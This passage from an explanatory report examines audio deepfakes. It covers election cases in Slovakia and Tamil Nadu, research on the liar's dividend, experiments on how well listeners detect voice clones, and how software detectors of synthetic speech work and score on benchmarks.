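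The best-known election case is a recording that spread online in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. In it, two speakers who sound like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discuss how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made it harder to answer the recording publicly. Progressive Slovakia lost to Smer, Robert Fico's party, by about 18% to 23%.

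That much is well established, but the recording's effect on votes is not. Some commentators described the election as the first that a deepfake had swung. To account for the gap of five percentage points, the recording would have had to move about one voter in forty from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or about twice as many if those voters had instead chosen smaller parties or stayed at home. The timing and the result don't show how many people heard the recording, believed it and changed their vote.

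The result looked like an upset partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead. But the recording can't easily explain why the polls and the count differed. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so their figures would already have reflected any votes the recording had changed.

The Slovak and Californian clips were also meant to do different things. The supposed Bass remarks are mostly offensive opinion, so the damage depends almost entirely on whether she said them. The Slovak recording is a supposed confession. If Šimečka had said those words, they would have been evidence that his party was planning fraud. Once people reject the attribution claim, the recording gives them no reason to believe the content claim, although somebody could still have been buying votes.

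### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in 2019. If software produced the Bass clip, her denial was true and the term doesn't apply to it, but outsiders can't always tell a true denial from a false one.

The liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing a real recording as fake, depends on how common people think fakes are. If voters think that two in every hundred damaging clips are fake, they will probably conclude that a politician who calls a clip a deepfake is lying. If they think that forty in a hundred are, the same excuse about the same recording becomes plausible. Publicity about fakes can therefore help people dismiss real recordings, even if they have never cloned a voice.

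Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, looked for the effect in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Most read about the scandal, but some in two of the experiments watched a video of it.

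In four of the experiments, some participants then saw a statement in which the politician dismissed the scandal as misinformation or a deepfake. The researchers wrote two versions of this statement, one stressing how hard it is to know what is true these days and the other blaming political opponents. A control group saw no response from the politician.

The denials worked against written reports. Across the four experiments, support for the politician rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the appeal to uncertainty and by 0.21 after the attack on opponents. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% after a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

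Video was much harder to dismiss. Only one of the four tests with video showed a significant gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, just after the elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong.

The denials had a less clear effect on what people thought had happened. Participants in the last experiment were asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words. In the control group, 44% thought so, compared with 36% and 35% after the two kinds of denial. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and mostly found no significant change in belief. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

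Another experiment compared claiming misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. Claiming misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be chance. "I never said that" may therefore work about as well as "that's a deepfake", which would weaken the case that new technology is responsible for the dividend. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may themselves have become more effective now that people know about fakes, but their data can't show whether this is true.

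None of the experiments used audio alone. A recording of a real voice may be more convincing than a written report, but it may be easier to dismiss than video because it doesn't show the speaker or the setting. The experiments also predate the cheapest and most convincing voice clones. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain, which gives fact-checkers a reason to examine real recordings as well as fake ones.

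Politicians were dismissing recordings as fake before modern voice cloning. Schiff and colleagues mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 rejected recordings of derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Fouts did not need a plausible cloning tool to make that claim, but a politician in the same position now can point to several.

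Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, made that argument in April 2023. Two recordings had appeared in which a voice like his attacks his own party, the DMK. In the first, according to Scroll.in's *Tamil Nadu minister says audio clips of him criticising DMK are fake*, the voice accuses the chief minister's son and son-in-law of amassing illicit wealth. In the second, it criticises the DMK and praises the rival BJP.

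The South First's *PTR responds* (2023) reports that Thiagarajan called the first recording "malicious, fabricated" and attached two technical analyses. K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in the state, dismissed the analysis as the work of the DMK's own IT team. According to The News Minute, he also asked what was stopping the minister from requesting an independent forensic examination. In a video a few days later, Thiagarajan showed examples of faked footage. The Weekend Leader's *TN Finance Minister PTR Thiagarajan Claims Audio Tape Released by State BJP* (2023) quotes his argument that if machines could make such convincing video, they could certainly fake audio. This argument shows only that a fake was possible, which is true of almost any recording.

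In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the news site Rest of World suggested that this could be India's first high-profile case of the liar's dividend. Specialists who examined the recordings for the site judged the second authentic but couldn't rule out tampering in the first. Thiagarajan has denied both. If the specialists were right about the second recording, his denial of it was false, but the denial would count as a liar's dividend only if it also helped him. The chief minister moved him out of the finance ministry the following month, so any benefit was limited.

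People other than the speaker can also dismiss a real recording because they mistakenly believe it is fake. In September 2026, a community note, a correction that users of X attach to a post, treated a real video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising Karen Bass and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as fake. A Lead Stories fact-checker ran the original upload through six detection tools, all of which rated it real, and found earlier news coverage of his remarks (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). An audio clip with no news coverage of the original remarks would have been harder to check.

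### Why audio works so well

A forger who uses only sound, as in a voicemail, has fewer things to get right because there is no picture to match. In the fake job interviews that the FBI describes, the applicant's lips don't quite match the words, or a cough can be heard but not seen. The lack of a picture also helps a politician who wants to dismiss a real recording. Video may show a room, a suit or a bystander that reporters can trace, but a short audio clip may contain only a voice.

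An ordinary phone call also cuts off the highest and lowest frequencies and compresses the rest, so people are used to hearing their relatives sound thin or slightly metallic and can blame the connection for a clone's flaws. When a recording is genuine, the poor quality gives an expert less to examine and makes it easier for the speaker to deny it.

Audio also spreads easily in private. A voice message can pass through dozens of family and neighbourhood groups, and each person receives it from somebody they trust. Journalists may not see it for hours, and a later correction may not reach the same groups. By then it can be impossible to find the first sender or the original file, which an honest source would need to produce and a forger would want to hide. The people impersonating American officials also rely on privacy when they move targets to encrypted apps, where colleagues are unlikely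 to overhear.

### Alarm and scepticism

Early in 2024, the Global Investigative Journalism Network published *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide for reporters preparing for that year's elections. It reported that experts expected "the year of AI-driven deepfakes", with potentially disastrous consequences for vulnerable democracies. In October 2026, commentators were still asking whether the Talarico recording was "the AI election deception incident we've been waiting for", the question that introduces the discussion in *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026). The wait counts against the more dramatic forecasts, though it doesn't prove that earlier fakes were harmless.

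Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that deepfakes call for a mainly technical response. The subtitle of his paper "Pyrite or Panic?" refers to an "institutional backstop". In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) place deepfakes in the long history of faked recordings, discuss what did and didn't happen in the 2024 elections, and consider how institutions and the law could respond with less focus on the technology.

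There is a good case for this kind of scepticism, because people have never had to trust a recording on its sound alone. A court can ask who made it and who has had it since, and a newspaper can call the person whose voice it seems to be. If these checks work, even a perfect clone may achieve little. The cases above partly support this view, since the Ohio health centre could answer the claim about Talarico without testing the audio. Treating every voice as suspect would also help people like Fouts.

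The sceptical case is weaker for private calls. A parent who hears what sounds like their child crying on the phone has no newsroom to check whether the call is real. Organisations with rules for checking payments also make mistakes, as the bank that transferred $108 million did. Checks also take time, and Slovakia's voters had little. On present evidence, fraud using cloned voices is more of a worry than cloned voices deciding elections, although the fraud figures are too crude to show how large the problem is.

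Farid is much more alarmed than Wilde, but his advice to families doesn't depend on detecting a clone. He tells them to hang up and call the person back, and to agree on a code word for emergencies. He and the attorney used a code word for the rest of their case.

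## Whether listeners notice a clone and believe it

A city treasurer who hears the mayor's cloned voice ask for an urgent payment could catch the fake by noticing that the speech is synthetic or that the voice isn't quite the mayor's. Researchers test these two abilities with different tasks. Whether people believe what the voice tells them is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it.

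### Telling synthetic speech from human speech

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate, pooling 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, when guessing would give 50%, but this average combines audio with images, text and video. For audio alone it was 62.1%, based on only eight results, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 83%. That range extends from worse than guessing to fairly good, so individual experiments are more informative.

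For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong ran an online game in which people heard one clip at a time, as often as they liked, and chose "real" or "fake". The game repeated one from 2021 that had used older systems. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden robocall, and played listeners clips that averaged about five seconds. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues also used ElevenLabs, cloning 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. In one experiment British listeners heard only real voices and clones, and in another they also heard synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular.

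A coin toss would score 50% in both of the right-hand columns.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 472 | 13 older systems | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 42% | 62% |
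| Lavan and colleagues, with invented voices | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 30% | 72% |

Neither column means much without the other, because a listener who calls everything real gets every real voice right. Psychologists therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A listener's score is $z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of real voices that the listener calls human and $F$ is the share of clones. The function $z$ converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A listener who can't tell clones from people scores 0. When Lavan and colleagues played only real voices and clones, $H$ was 62% and $F$ was 58%, which gives 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. Their listeners' average score was 0.10, not significantly above zero. In the experiment with invented voices, the average was 0.13, which was significant but tiny.

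The same calculation on the averages of Barrington and colleagues gives about 0.7, so their listeners had some ability to tell clones from real voices. The recordings may explain the difference. Lavan and colleagues used single sentences read aloud and removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the real voices and the clones. Barrington and colleagues left these in, and their listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech.

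Players seem to have become both more suspicious of real speech and less able to tell it from fakes. They doubted more real clips and caught slightly fewer fakes, and by the formula above, d-prime fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. The second part of that conclusion is doubtful, because greater suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes. Detection also varied widely by type of system, with players catching 76.8% of fakes from flow-matching systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use.

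The suspicion may not come from everyday life. At least two of the three collections that supplied the real clips in 2026 did not exist in 2021, so the clips may have been harder to judge. Listeners' judgments of real clips also depend on which fakes they hear alongside them. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners called the same 40 real recordings human 81% of the time when the alternatives were invented voices, but only 62% of the time when they were clones. Players who hear convincing fakes in a game may come to doubt the real clips in that game without doubting their relatives on the phone. If the distrust carries over, it will increase the liar's dividend.

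### Scores for whole fakes and partial ones

Researchers at Brno University of Technology tested 82 ordinary listeners on recordings of English-speaking public figures. Each recording had four sentences, and the listeners classified every sentence as genuine or synthetic. Malinka and colleagues give the results as F1 scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of synthetic sentences that listeners flagged, $FP$ is the number of genuine sentences they flagged, and $FN$ is the number of synthetic sentences they missed. A perfect score is 1. For wholly synthetic recordings, the listeners scored 0.92 on those made with YourTTS, a free system from 2022, but only 0.48 on those made with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs.

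A wholly synthetic recording contains no genuine sentences to flag by mistake, so $FP$ is zero. An F1 score of 0.92 therefore means that listeners flagged about 85% of the YourTTS sentences, and 0.48 means that they flagged about 32% of the ElevenLabs ones, not about half. The scores for the professional examiners who took the same test fit this calculation. F1 has no fixed chance level, but on this test tossing a coin would have caught half the sentences and scored 0.67. The listeners scored well below that on the ElevenLabs sentences because they weren't guessing and mostly took the commercial clone for a human being.

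For partial spoofs, in which one of the four sentences was synthetic, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.29. This score takes false alarms into account, and guessing by coin toss would score about 0.33. Comparing the 0.29 with the 0.48 for complete fakes therefore can't show which kind people find harder.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 American listeners to mark the stretches that sounded artificial in 20 clips: five genuine, five wholly synthetic and ten mixed. The fakes came from five open systems and ElevenLabs. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows. Listeners marked 8.3% of the windows in wholly synthetic clips, compared with 3.6% in genuine ones. In mixed clips they marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows, perhaps because the surrounding real speech gave a contrast, but also 11.4% of the genuine windows.

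Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance. That is a harsh reading, because any window a listener left unmarked counted as a vote for "genuine", and listeners marked very little. They marked synthetic speech about twice as often as genuine speech. They also rated it lower in quality, so some may have heard that something was off without being able to say where. When the researchers combined the listeners' marks, all five wholly synthetic clips came out as mixed. The listeners' average confidence was 71.5%, but their combined verdicts were right on only 12 of the 20 clips.

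### Recognising the person

In a separate test of identity, Barrington and colleagues played 304 other listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical (median) listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Guessing would give 50%.

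The clones were therefore much closer to their targets than a natural soundalike was, though not perfect. About 59% of listeners judged every pair of real clips from the same speaker to be the same person, but only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone. Together with the real-or-fake test, this suggests that people are more likely to catch a clone because it sounds artificial than because it sounds like somebody else, so knowing a voice well protects them less than it seems to.

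The listeners were comparing strangers, whereas the treasurer has heard the mayor in hundreds of meetings. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) reports a survey in which people could more easily tell real speech from synthetic speech when they were more familiar with the speaker. That is encouraging for colleagues and families, but the survey used systems that are now several generations old, its participants were sitting calmly at a computer, and no one in any of these experiments heard a clone of their own child in distress.

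### What laboratory tests leave out

Nearly everyone in these real-or-fake tests knew that some of the voices were fake. In *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech*, Prudký, Firc and Malinka tested people who hadn't been told to expect a fake. According to FIT BUT, the Brno faculty where they worked, the researchers told 31 people that the study was about how easy voice messages were to use, and slipped one deepfake into the conversation. Nobody reacted to it, and only one person later said they had noticed anything specific. Yet once the researchers explained the real purpose, 83.9% picked out the fake message, which suggests that most people could hear the flaws when they listened for them.

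This is a small experiment with an older fake, but it is the best evidence that laboratory scores overstate how well people detect fake voices in everyday life. Barrington and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, because their participants only had to listen to the voice. A treasurer taking a call about a payment is also thinking about the payment.

Clean audio probably matters less than attention, and its effect could go either way, because a bad line can hide a clone's flaws or make a real caller sound artificial. Listeners in experiments by Barrington and colleagues often used background noise as a clue, but the researchers found no sign that it helped. Erscoi and Kinnunen made their test more realistic by adding street and other everyday sounds to the clips, but they did not compare these clips with clean versions.

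In real life, listeners also have clues that laboratory tests remove. The treasurer may know that the mayor is on a plane, never phones about invoices and calls everyone by their surname. The attorney who became suspicious of a fake Hany Farid had a whole conversation to judge, rather than five seconds of someone reading a sentence. Context can also mislead listeners. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which students' judgments of real and fake recordings varied when the material had political connotations. Urgency, which is common in phone fraud, is missing from all of these tests and would be hard to add ethically.

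Fakes are also rarer on the phone than in many experiments, where half of the clips are synthetic. Suppose that ten in every thousand calls from familiar voices were clones, and that the treasurer judged the calls as accurately as the average listener in the study by Barrington and colleagues. The treasurer would catch about six of the ten clones but would also suspect about 323 genuine callers, so fewer than one suspicion in fifty would be correct. Most people avoid such false alarms by rarely suspecting anyone, which is how a deepfake voice message can pass without comment.

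### Whether a voice makes a claim more convincing

A driver who hears the bridge clip may believe that the mayor is speaking and still doubt that the bridge is closed. There is only weak evidence for one worry about audio deepfakes, that people find a spoken claim more convincing than the same claim in writing.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, showed 501 people 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump and told them that half were fabricated. Participants judged 57% of the speeches correctly from transcripts alone, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The order was the same in a larger run with 41,313 website visitors, who were correct on 43% of transcripts and 74% of audio clips. Hearing a fabricated speech made people better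 at rejecting it, because the delivery gave them more evidence than the words did.

That advantage depends on flaws in the delivery. In another of their experiments, 302 people watched videos of politicians. They correctly identified 83% of the deepfakes of the two presidents when a voice actor had supplied the speech, but 72% when text-to-speech software trained on the presidents' voices had generated it. These are also two of the most familiar voices in the world. A good clone of a less familiar voice might give listeners no warning and make the words seem authentic.

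Earlier work on politics is mixed, and none of the experiments described here shows that sound by itself makes a message much more convincing. Groh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Barari and colleagues in which people were about equally good at telling true from false in video, audio and text. It used six political deepfakes and nine unaltered videos, and Groh and colleagues suggest that signs of satire may have given some of the deepfakes away. They also cite an experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio, and another in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its words alone.

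These political experiments mostly concern the attribution claim. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of belief in the content claim. In the study, 365 Americans each watched a seven-minute video lesson about viruses, either the original or a version with a synthetic face, synthetic narration or both. They were asked only afterwards whether the video had been altered. Synthetic narration alone did not significantly change how accurate, authentic and believable people found the message. The version with both a synthetic face and synthetic narration scored 5.64 out of 7, compared with 6.18 for the original. People learned about as much from every version.

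So a synthetic voice can deliver information about as well as a human one, at least when the subject is uncontroversial and the speaker is unknown. But the treasurer would not pay an unknown speaker. Much of a clone's power probably comes from the authority or affection people attach to the person it imitates, which the lesson about viruses could not test.

How a voice sounds may also affect whether listeners believe it. When Lavan and colleagues asked people to rate voices from 0 to 100, clones seemed slightly more dominant than real voices (49.4 against 44.0) and about equally trustworthy. The invented voices seemed both more dominant and a little more trustworthy than real people (57.9 against 53.8 for trust). But the listeners were judging strangers reading sentences about rainbows, and did not have to believe or act on anything they heard. Lavan and colleagues also cite research in which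 hearing a person, rather than reading a transcript, made the person seem more employable and made opponents in an argument seem more human. A voice can clearly improve people's opinion of a speaker, but it is much less clear whether this makes them accept a false claim.

A voice can manipulate listeners through its tone without impersonating anyone. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine how a commercial service could use the characteristics of a synthetic Mandarin voice to favour one piece of false information over the alternatives.

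### Warnings and training

Few people listen for a fake unprompted, but a warning can make them do so. *Hello, It's Me* describes a survey in which people who knew that some of the speech might be fake were better at spotting it. The Brno participants suddenly succeeded after the researchers explained the experiment, which also suggests that a warning helps, although by then they also knew that there was a deepfake to find.

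More detailed framing seems to make little further difference to detection once people are already listening for fakes. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners that a malicious group was targeting a social media platform, and others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. This had no reliable effect on detection. A note saying that the recording came from a verified source, attached to clips at random, also had no reliable effect.

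Warnings also have a drawback, because people suspect real recordings too. Among people who saw the unaltered lesson about viruses, 14% thought someone had altered it and another 39% weren't sure. Across all four versions, those who suspected alteration tended to find the message less credible (a correlation of −0.40). Wegmann and colleagues take this to mean that suspicion reduces credibility, but people who already doubted the message may have been more likely to suspect the video.

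Training has improved people's ability to detect audio deepfakes only slightly, if at all. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. They spotted 73% of the deepfakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about twelve minutes of stories, with each voice labeled as human or AI. The AI voices were clones from GPT-SoVITS. Average sensitivity to human speech (d-prime) rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the change was not statistically significant. For the better clones, fine-tuned on each speaker, it rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

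After the training, listeners were more likely to answer "AI", whatever they heard. Two-thirds of the sentences were synthetic, so they may simply have learned that "AI" was usually the right answer. Yet recordings of their brain activity showed different responses to human and synthetic speech after the training but not before it. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to develop better training. That might work, but a brain response doesn't protect people from scams if it doesn't affect their judgment.

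Practice with immediate feedback seems to help somewhat more. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after each clip, accuracy was 67% in people's first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than fifteen. Accuracy levelled off after about twenty rounds. Some of the gain may have come from weaker players quitting sooner. Diel and colleagues found that feedback, help from AI and exaggeration of a fake's flaws brought average accuracy to 65%, but the benefit was clearest for video. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed attempts to improve detection and found mixed results.

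Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a caller should keep the conversation going and ask open-ended questions, because listeners in their study did better with longer, less scripted speech. This advice is sensible against a prepared script but less reliable against live voice conversion, where the forger's own hesitations can make the clone sound spontaneous. The treasurer would do better to ask something only the mayor would know.

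## How synthetic speech is detected, and how well

People who can't tell by ear whether a voice is synthetic can run the recording through a deepfake detector. The software checks the recording's origin by scoring how closely the speech resembles synthetic speech.

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on clean English clips, far fewer than human listeners do. They do worse on noisy, compressed or unfamiliar audio, and some do no better than guessing.

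### From sound wave to verdict

Most current detectors build on a large speech model that someone else has trained. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) describe a typical one in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*. It receives the recording as a waveform, with 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, and passes it to XLS-R, a free model that learned the general patterns of speech from 436,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages. XLS-R divides the waveform into 50 frames a second and processes them in 24 layers, each of which describes every frame with 1,024 numbers, called features. The early layers mainly capture how a frame sounds, the middle layers speech sounds and rhythm, and the late layers something closer to the words.

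A four-second clip therefore produces about 200 sets of features in each layer. The detector reduces them to one summary by taking a weighted average:

$$u = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the features of frame $t$, $T$ is the number of frames, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. During training, the detector learns to give more weight to the frames that best separate synthetic speech from human speech. A classifier then turns the summary into a score between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

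$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot u + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers $w$ and $b$ until synthetic clips score high and bona fide clips score low. The detector then compares a clip's score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it labels a clip that scores 0.7 "synthetic". Beheshti and colleagues use a slightly larger classifier that combines summaries from four layers, and they leave XLS-R unchanged.

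A detector's score depends on which recordings its developers trained it on and how many of them were synthetic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean there is a 70% chance the clip is fake. Fact-checkers often have trouble interpreting such scores, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*, a framework from the human rights organisation WITNESS for judging detection tools.

### Traces and shortcuts

Each way of making synthetic speech can leave its own traces. According to Singh and colleagues, the text-to-speech system MeloTTS tends to produce faint repeating patterns at high frequencies, while Maya1's codec tokens can leave small rounding errors or a slight mismatch between the rhythm and the fine detail. The researchers inferred these traces from how the systems work and did not test which ones their detectors respond to.

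Developers often don't know what a detector relies on, because they train it on thousands of clips labeled "bona fide" or "synthetic" and it learns whatever separates the two groups, which may have nothing to do with speech synthesis. If every real recording in the training set starts with half a second of room noise and every synthetic one starts at once, the detector can get nearly perfect results by measuring the pause. But it will then flag a real announcement by the mayor if somebody has trimmed the beginning. Earlier researchers had found that silence can carry clues specific to one dataset, so Beheshti and colleagues cut it from both ends of their training clips.

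Codecs and recording conditions can mislead a detector in the same way. If the real training clips are studio files and the fakes have all been heavily compressed, the detector may learn to recognise compression. It would then flag a genuine voice message because a messaging app had compressed it. Many developers add echo, noise or compression to their training clips to prevent this, which varies the recording conditions but doesn't add new kinds of synthetic speech.

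In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, Thani, Singh and Singh (2026) report that their detector was about 95% accurate when trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. Accuracy fell to about 63% when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, even though they had adjusted the features to make the two datasets more alike. For one choice of training and test dataset, the same kind of detector without those adjustments got 52%, where guessing would get 50%.

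### False alarms, misses and the equal error rate

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a bona fide clip that it flags as synthetic, and a miss is a synthetic clip that it passes as genuine. Both rates depend on the threshold, $\tau$:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{bona fide clips scoring } \tau \text{ or more}}{\text{all bona fide clips}} \qquad M(\tau) = \frac{\text{synthetic clips scoring below } \tau}{\text{all synthetic clips}}$$

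Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate $F$ equals the miss rate $M$. A detector with an EER of 5% flags 5% of the genuine clips and misses 5% of the fakes at that threshold. Another common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random synthetic clip scores higher than a random genuine one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

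The EER is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the threshold a developer chose. But using a detector requires choosing a threshold, and finding the equal-error threshold requires knowing which clips are fake. In *ICLAD*, Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026) ran a well-regarded detector with the usual threshold of 0.5 on SpoofCeleb, a collection of less controlled speech than the studio recordings used in older tests. The detector's accuracy was 50.1%, and its other metrics were what it would have got by giving almost every clip the same label. The genuine and fake clips had overlapping scores, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

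A user may also care much more about one kind of mistake than the other. One detector that Singh and colleagues tested had an EER of 27% on MeloTTS speech. If a bank set the threshold so that only 1% of those fakes got through, the detector would reject 85% of genuine callers.

### Old benchmarks and newer ones

AASIST, published in 2022, is the usual example of a detector that does well in the laboratory but poorly elsewhere. Beheshti and colleagues give its equal error rate (EER) as 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019, a set of clean recordings from a long-running series of research challenges, but 34.8% on In-the-Wild, a 2022 collection of deepfakes found on the internet. Newer detectors have closed most of that gap. The EERs in the table come from Beheshti and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors.

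| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83% | 34.8% |
| Unchanged XLS-R, all layers | 5.27% | 6.90% |
| Unchanged XLS-R, four selected layers | 3.22% | 4.94% |
| XLS-R retrained throughout | 0.10% | 4.78% |
| AntiDeepfake, with a larger XLS-R | not given | 1.20% |

The first four detectors were all trained on ASVspoof 2019, so the improvement on In-the-Wild came mostly from better features. Results on ASVspoof 2019 are also poor predictors of results on In-the-Wild. AASIST easily beats the two detectors with an unchanged XLS-R on ASVspoof 2019, but makes at least five times as many errors as they do on In-the-Wild. *DetectZoo* also includes a test of six detectors on 1,000 clips from ASVspoof 2019, and all six had AUCs above 0.978, so further testing on that benchmark would add little.

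ASVspoof 5 is harder. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that its speech comes from far more volunteers, in varied surroundings, and that some of its fakes are deliberately altered to evade detectors. The four-layer detector has an EER of 11.03% on the main test, compared with 0.86% on a smaller development set. Beheshti and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the deliberate alterations. That is doubtful, because *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that the main test also has a wider range of synthesis methods and runs its clips through various codecs.

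Commercial detectors do much better on ASVspoof 5. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's ARCAS 290M, compared with 0.38% to 0.79% for other commercial systems on a public leaderboard. Reality Defender's entry in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 5.5%.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on recordings that people had actually suspected were fake. Its 56.5 hours of audio, in 42 languages, came from social media posts that users had flagged and from submissions to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists. Three open detectors that had AUCs of about 1 on ASVspoof 2019 scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on this audio. AASIST scored lowest, slightly worse than guessing. After the researchers trained the same detectors on 60% of the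 collection, their AUCs on the rest rose to between 0.88 and 0.92, so the earlier low scores were due to the training data rather than the detectors' designs.

The best commercial detector labelled 89% of the audio correctly in December 2024, but that figure may be too high. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. They were therefore less likely to label a fake correctly if those detectors missed it.

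### Tests on recent voices

Singh and colleagues tested three open detectors on speech from Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS, and found that none was best on all three. A detector based on the speech recogniser Whisper had its lowest equal error rate (EER) on MeloTTS (17%) and its highest on Maya1 (36%). One based on XLS-R had an EER of 7% on Dia2 but 27%, its highest, on MeloTTS. The researchers work for UncovAI, which sells a detector. UncovAI's detector did very well on all three systems, with F1 scores between 0.985 and 0.999, but the researchers report only F1 for it, so it is hard to compare with the others.

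Podonos runs a broader comparison, a leaderboard whose answers it keeps secret. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 recent speech systems, including ElevenLabs. Podonos converts the clips into six file formats in nearly equal numbers and scores each detector at its normal threshold. Selvarajan and colleagues reproduce the results of 29 October 2026, and the table shows seven of the 28 detectors.

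| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AntiDeepfake (open) | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AASIST (open) | 52.6% | 51.1% |

Thirteen detectors were at least 95% accurate, up from two in May, and ARCAS made only three mistakes. Recent voice clones clearly contain traces that software can find, even when people can't hear them. But a buyer could still choose a product that flags half of all genuine callers. Relying on a single benchmark is also risky. AntiDeepfake had an EER of 1.20% on In-the-Wild but missed more than half of the fakes here. This may be partly because of its threshold, since the detector hardly ever flagged genuine speech.

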